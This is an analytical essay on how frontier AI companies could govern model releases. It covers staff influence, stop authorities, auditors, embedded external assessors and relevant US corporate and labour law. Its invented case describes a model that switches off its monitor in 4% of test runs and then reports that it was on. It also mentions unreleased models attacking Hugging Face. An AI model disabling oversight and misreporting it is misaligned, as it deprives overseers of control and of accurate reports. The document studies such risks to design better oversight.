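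The public record probably understates what researchers achieve in private. If a researcher persuades her manager to run another week of tests, neither is likely to tell a journalist, whereas donations to super PACs are public by law. But the hypothetical protest by 100 researchers suggests that some of the difference is real, because delaying a major model costs a company far more than endorsing a bill.

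### The objection from Washington

Some officials think the researchers already have too much influence. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, which makes them hard to negotiate with. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to a safety accord it had recently signed with the president.

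Researchers' informal influence over their employers raises a question of legitimacy. Voters can remove the officials who negotiate with an AI company, but they have no control over a few hundred researchers who might make the company back out of a deal. The researchers are also highly paid and mostly live in a few cities, and their views on risk may differ from the public's.

Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, argued when he signed the petition that democratic processes rather than individual companies should determine the pace of AI progress. He said this is impossible unless the public and policymakers know what the companies are doing. On this view, researchers who press for transparency laws are giving elected governments more control.

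That is a good defence of the petition, which asked the government to act. It works less well for the letter about military contracts, because the staff wanted their employers to refuse terms that an elected government had requested. They could reply that a company may decline to sell something and its employees may decline to build it, and that the executives who would otherwise decide alone weren't elected either. The government's objection is stronger against researchers who secretly obstruct an agreement than against those who argue in public, where officials can answer them.

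### Should worried researchers stay?

On October 8, 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice contradicts a common view among safety-minded staff at these companies that they do more good inside.

One argument for leaving is that even safety work helps a company move faster. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and respected safety researchers make their employer look responsible and attract idealistic recruits. If the company proceeds despite their objections, their skill and reputation have helped it without changing its decision. People who leave can also speak more freely and work for regulators or outside evaluators, which cannot match the companies' pay.

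The main argument for staying is that someone else would take the job. Suppose a replacement does nine-tenths as much for the company's progress but cares half as much about safety. Resigning would then slow the company only slightly but remove a good deal of caution. Employees also see problems that outsiders can't, talk to the colleagues who build the models, and can report lawbreaking with evidence. If every worried researcher left, the remaining staff would be those least likely to notice a danger or object to it, as in Hirschman's declining school.

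A researcher who is hard to replace contributes the most to the company's progress by staying, but she also has the most influence over the company, so whether she should stay depends on whether her objections change what it does. The events of 2026 suggest that researchers have a better chance of changing a company's politics than of delaying a model. The case for staying is stronger for people who have access to important test results or a recognized role in judging them, and weaker for those whose objections nobody has to hear.

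Leaving has had mixed results. When safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and Daniel Kokotajlo called the race to build more capable AI "reckless", the company replied that it was proud of its safety record and valued "rigorous debate" (Fortune, 2024), but it did not promise to slow down. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement, however, had already helped end OpenAI's use of them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned in 2026 with a seat on the committee that can halt its releases. Few researchers who stayed have gained comparable authority, but few who leave can expect a similar invitation.

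Hirschman saw a particular difficulty in leaving an organization that harms the public. A customer who switches brands escapes the bad product, but a researcher who quits an AI company still lives with whatever it builds. This gives her a reason to stay and argue. Because that reason seems to grow stronger as the company becomes more dangerous, it can become an excuse for never leaving. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and ignore them.

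A researcher can protect herself against this by deciding in advance what would make her resign, such as a release over the safety staff's objections, and telling colleagues she trusts. If twenty researchers settle on the same condition, the company risks losing them all at once, which would hurt it more than twenty resignations spread over two years.

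## Which arrangements would suit a frontier AI developer?

Suppose a frontier AI developer plans to release a model in ten days. A researcher runs an alignment test in which the model does software work while a second program monitors it. In 4% of runs, the model switches off the monitor and then reports that it was on. The company's safety framework allows at most 1%. Her manager blames the test, because the model may have guessed that the situation was simulated. A better test would take three weeks. The chief executive wants to keep the release date, and nobody knows yet whether the researcher or her manager is right.

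Without a special arrangement, her manager can stop the result from going any further. Each of the five designs below would give her another way to get it considered.

### A director elected by the staff

The researcher could take the result to a colleague whom the staff had elected to the board. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, so the colleague could get the test logs even if her manager refused to share them. But the bylaws might not let a single director call a meeting, and the next regular meeting might come after the release. Even at a meeting, the colleague would have only one vote in seven, on a decision the board may normally leave to executives.

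Her legal protection would also be uncertain, because SB 53 might not cover a report to a director who works in sales and has no clear authority to investigate.

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, would give staff much more power by having these "labor investors" elect a second chamber alongside the board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and the staff's chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras argues that AI changes too fast for outside regulators to keep up, and that the people who build it learn of its risks first.

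If the release counted as a main strategic decision, the staff's chamber could stop it. However, employees of AI companies are often large shareholders, and they might vote for a launch that made them richer. The chamber could also strengthen the chief executive. A similar chamber at OpenAI in November 2023 would probably have blocked Sam Altman's dismissal. That may have been the right outcome, but it would have left the board with less control over him.

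### A technical authority with its own budget

A technical authority would set the tests that a model must pass, and the company could not release a model without its approval. Like NASA's technical authorities and the Navy's SUBSAFE office, it would have its own funding and chain of command. The company's board would set the authority's budget, and the authority's head would report to the independent directors.

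If the researcher's test were one of the requirements, the result would reach the authority automatically. The authority could withhold approval, and only the independent directors could override that decision, giving their reasons in writing. Her manager would then have to show that the test was flawed, instead of her having to prove that the model was dangerous.

The researcher's risk would depend on where she worked. The executive in charge of the launch might set her pay if she worked on the launch team, but would not if she worked for the authority.

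Stopping a model's release may not be enough, because the company's staff have probably used the model for weeks by then, and it may already be writing the company's code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommends testing models for secret pursuit of unintended aims before a company uses them internally. It also proposes an oversight board that would make the final decisions on internal use, and a separate team that would help the board enforce the rules. The board could be an outside body or a team within a government agency.

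Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, contributed to the report. A year after the report, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which supports the report's main concern. In the invented case, authority to halt only the release would leave the model running inside the company during the three weeks of further testing.

### A staff council on safety

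A company could give an elected staff council the right to see safety results and comment on them before a release. If the council had to receive the results at least seven days ahead, it would learn of a failed test in time to object. The chief executive could still go ahead, but would have to answer the council's comments in writing and give reasons for the decision.

A right to be consulted is of little use if the company can ignore it. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in public protest, but resigning gave them no way to stop the plan.

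The council could comment as a group, so the researcher would not have to sign anything, but her manager would still know who ran the test. If the result leaked from the council, he might suspect her.

### A protected right to go to independent directors

A company could let any researcher take a safety objection straight to its independent directors. It could also promise that, for two years afterward, it would not dismiss her or cut her pay without the directors' consent, much as German employers need a works council's consent to dismiss its members. American law requires the audit committee of a listed company to have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. A company could adopt a similar procedure for complaints about model safety.

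The directors could hear of the failed test within a day, without her manager's permission. If they had stop authority, they could halt the release; otherwise, they would have to persuade the full board. Either way, they would face two conflicting explanations of a technical result and might have nobody independent to help them choose.

A frontier AI developer could benefit from an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that auditors could challenge biased readings of test results and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Employees might trust auditors more than they trust managers, and the company would have less reason to fear a leak than if employees went to an outsider.

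Schuett concedes that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, see advantages in combining an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists. They find that audits of a model's behaviour need the scarcest skills and go out of date fastest, while audits of how a company makes decisions are cheaper and stay useful for longer.

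In the hypothetical case, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the model had recognized the simulation. But she could confirm that the 1% limit applied and check whether the rules let a manager disregard a failed test because he doubted it. Those findings might be enough for the directors to demand a delay.

### Outside experts on the board

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would rely on advice from inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the board, and require periodic audits. The venture capital industry's trade association might keep a list of candidates.

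Such a committee would probably understand the failed test better than most boards. However, the proposal doesn't explicitly let it stop a release, and a periodic audit could easily miss a problem that appears ten days before a release. A list kept by investors' own association would also be an odd place to find people meant to resist commercial pressure. And if only one state passed the law, companies could incorporate elsewhere.

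Another option is to put the experts in a separate organization. Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, which is very hard to do for a board of employees. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly this way. Meta funded it through a trust several years in advance so that the company could not easily use money as leverage. But a company could still break the contract and pay damages, which might cost it less than delaying a release.

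Outside experts learn about the company more slowly than employees do, and they depend on what it shows them. One remedy is to place independent evaluators inside the company to examine its models and report to the experts.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

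| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
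| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

The case for such access is that outsiders usually test a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more embedded work, but the facts of the attack support its argument.

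Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the participants and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

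Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

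In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

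Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems fair. One strength of the terms is that, unlike in a secret review, both Apollo and Transluce may tell the public how restrictions affected their conclusions. Outsiders should therefore at least learn if OpenAI refuses access to something important.

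The pilot would help only a little in the invented case. Transluce might find the failed test if OpenAI had included it in the material under review, but could not publish the result while the model was internal. If the researcher contacted Apollo without approval, OpenAI would find out, and few employees would take that risk after the October dismissals. An assessor who learned of the failure could not stop the release unless the committee acted.

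### The invented case under the five designs

| Design | Who learns of the failed test | Who can stop the release | Who can override | What the researcher risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff-elected director | The director, then the board | A majority of the board | Nobody, if the board decides | Retaliation, with uncertain legal protection |
| Technical authority | The authority, automatically | The authority | Independent directors, with written reasons | Little if she works for the authority, more if she works on the launch team |
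| Staff council | The council, seven days or more before release | Nobody on the council | The chief executive can reject its advice | Suspicion if the result leaks |
| Protected right to go to independent directors | Independent directors, within a day | Those directors, if they have stop authority | The full board, unless the rules forbid it | Lost projects or goodwill, but not dismissal without the directors' consent |
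| Outside experts with embedded assessors | Assessors, if the test is within their remit, then the experts | The experts, if they have stop authority | Whoever the company's rules name | Dismissal if she talks to assessors without approval |

The technical authority is the only one of the five that would stop the release without someone first having to speak up. But it would fail if she had found a danger that none of its required tests covered, so she would then need the right to go to the independent directors.

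### What American law allows

A staff council carries the greatest legal risk. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act makes it illegal for an employer "to dominate or interfere with the formation" of a labor organization, or to support one financially. Congress passed the ban in 1935 to stop companies from creating company-controlled unions that kept independent ones out. The Louisiana Law Blog warns that non-union employers sometimes forget such rules apply to them.

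The leading case is the National Labor Relations Board's *Electromation, Inc.* (1992). Electromation, a nonunion manufacturer, responded to employee complaints in 1989 by setting up "action committees" to discuss matters such as bonuses and attendance. The Board ruled that these committees were labor organizations and that the company dominated them, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Electromation, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, a committee can count as a labor organization even if it only makes proposals and never bargains.

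The ban covers committees that deal with working conditions, including employees' physical safety. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 8 Employee Committees as Employer-Dominated Unions* (2008) lists two later rulings, one in 1993 against safety committees at the chemical company du Pont and one in 1999 against a council of employee-owners at Polaroid. Calling a body a safety committee or giving its members stock therefore doesn't make it legal.

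Model safety is a different subject from workplace safety. In 1994, another appeals court allowed a committee that Peninsula General Hospital had formed to discuss nursing practice, even though the hospital's vice president of nursing sat on it. The law firm Venable (1995) explains that the committee did not exist mainly to deal with management on employment matters. A council that discussed only whether models were safe to release could make a similar argument.

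Such a council would have to avoid discussing launch bonuses and working hours, and probably complaints of retaliation. It could discuss the researcher's test result but might break the law by taking up her demotion. The labor board usually orders the employer to disband the council, so the financial risk is small, but staff would lose their council. Staff could reduce the risk by forming the council themselves, without the company's money.

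A body with real authority may fall outside the ban. In a 2001 case involving the can manufacturer Crown Cork & Seal, the labor board found that employee committees with power to make production decisions were not labor organizations, because they exercised management's authority instead of dealing with management.

Employees who exercise governance power over their employer may lose legal protection. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the university's full-time professors were managerial employees, because they effectively decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. The National Labor Relations Act does not give managerial employees the right to form a union, or protect them if their employer punishes them for acting together over pay or working conditions.

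A researcher who only tests models is probably not a manager, because the court distinguished professionals who do their ordinary work from those who set policy. A researcher who decides which models the company may release could be a manager, so a developer that gives researchers the power to stop releases should protect them by contract.

Under Delaware law, a company's charter can transfer some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the duties that come with them. A charter could give a technical authority the final decision on releases. The board would have to propose the amendment and the stockholders would have to approve it, after which executives could not reverse it by themselves.

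Directors' duties also make it harder for a board to ignore a warning. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021, another Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Stockholders have to show bad faith, which is difficult, and most successful claims involve a breach of law. Still, if the researcher's memo reaches the directors, doing nothing will be risky for them.

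Exchange rules limit how many employees can join a listed company's board. On a board of seven, four directors must normally be independent. If the chief executive and president take two of the other three seats, one is left for an elected researcher. A controlled company such as Anthropic can seat more insiders on its board, but none on its audit committee once a grace period ends. If that committee handled safety complaints, an elected researcher could not help decide them.

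### Secrecy and speed

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a person who knows how a company trains its models could give a rival a large advantage. But a director does not need that knowledge to order a delay. In the hypothetical case, the failure rate, the limit and some transcripts of the test would be enough.

The objection is stronger against auditors and assessors, who need technical detail to do their jobs. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving them different levels of access, setting time limits, and having them examine sensitive material in a secure room. Auditors on the company's payroll pose less of a security risk than outsiders but are less independent. A staff council has neither advantage, since it would show results to people who may not be able to interpret them.

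Speed matters because developers release models so often. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so a three-week test would take up about a fifth of the time between releases. Haste can be expensive too. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

A company could reduce the delay by running its alignment tests earlier and giving reviewers deadlines. For example, an objection could halt a release for at most five days unless the independent directors extended the halt. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day interval before it may use newly trained frontier models for research. A fixed interval gives reviewers time to work without asking for a delay for each model.

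Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the company intends to release the model anyway, the delay only keeps the public from learning about the flaw, so the directors should hear of it at once.

### Capture by management

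Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. The same could happen to a technical authority. Its head works in the same building as the people who want to launch, may own the same stock and may hope for a better job at the company. A separate budget removes only one source of pressure.

Outside assessors can also have conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Transluce takes no payment, but it needs OpenAI's agreement on the details of a larger assessment it plans for early 2027, and a harsh report might make that agreement harder to get. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may make the prospect of a job or contract less tempting.

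Who can override a stop matters as much as who can order one. Nine of the eleven members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. If the Foundation's board could overrule its safety committee, those nine would hold most of the votes. It would be safer to let only the other two members decide whether to override a stop.

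### How a veto changes who gets the job

Managers have more reason to choose an agreeable reviewer if the reviewer can stop their plans. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, five of them dangerous. It can appoint a cautious reviewer, who objects to 90% of the dangerous releases and 20% of the safe ones, or an agreeable one, who objects to 50% of the dangerous releases and 2% of the safe ones.

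If reviewers only advise, the chief executive may be happy to appoint the cautious candidate, because he can ignore her. After talking to her, he might, for example, act on two-thirds of her objections to dangerous releases and a fifth of her other objections. If reviewers have a veto, he would prefer the agreeable candidate.

| Arrangement | Dangerous releases stopped, out of 5 | Safe releases delayed, out of 95 |
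| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious reviewer who advises | 3.0 | About 4 |
| Agreeable reviewer with a veto | 2.5 | About 2 |
| Cautious reviewer with a veto | 4.5 | 19 |

With these figures, the veto makes the company less safe if the chief executive chooses who holds it. If someone else appoints the cautious reviewer, the veto makes the company much safer but also holds up 19 safe releases. Different figures could change the result. If the chief executive acted on only a third of the cautious reviewer's serious objections, advice would stop 1.5 dangerous releases, fewer than even an agreeable reviewer with a veto would stop.

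Giving researchers a veto may change how a company behaves before anyone is appointed to use it. Managers who expect the veto could hire fewer people likely to use it, or move the strongest critics to projects far from a release. They could also weaken the tests so that the reviewer rarely has grounds to object. But a team that knows it will need a reviewer's approval has a reason to consult her months ahead, when changes are easier to make.

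Independent directors should therefore appoint the head of a technical authority for a fixed term. Schuett and colleagues recommend that ethics board members should not lose their seats over their decisions, and the same rule would suit a technical authority. If a reviewer can impose only a short halt that directors can lift, her caution also burdens the company less, so managers have less reason to resist her appointment.

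### Combining the designs

A frontier AI developer would probably do best with a technical authority that can temporarily halt a model's release or internal use, and a committee of technically knowledgeable independent directors that decides whether to lift the halt. Researchers would have a protected right to go to the committee if the authority ignored them. The committee would need its own auditors or assessors so that it didn't have to rely on the two sides of the dispute for information.

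In the invented case, the authority would block the release on the day the model failed the test, and restrict the model's use inside the company. The researcher's manager would have five days to show that the test was flawed. An assessor would read the transcripts and tell the committee how well they supported his explanation. If the question was still unsettled, the committee would extend the halt for the three weeks the better test required. If the researcher turned out to be wrong, the company would have lost three weeks, and she would keep her job.

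A staff council could help with little extra work if, after each decision, it received a summary of the test result and the committee's reasons. Researchers would then see whether objections had any effect, and they could tell the committee if the summary left out something important. An elected director would help less, since the full board would seldom need to decide on a release.

The company would have to write the main parts of this arrangement into its charter or a binding agreement with a regulator, because executives can rewrite a policy when it becomes inconvenient. Few executives would give up that freedom voluntarily. OpenAI accepted a committee with stop authority when it needed California not to oppose its restructuring, which suggests developers are most likely to agree to such limits when they need something from a government.
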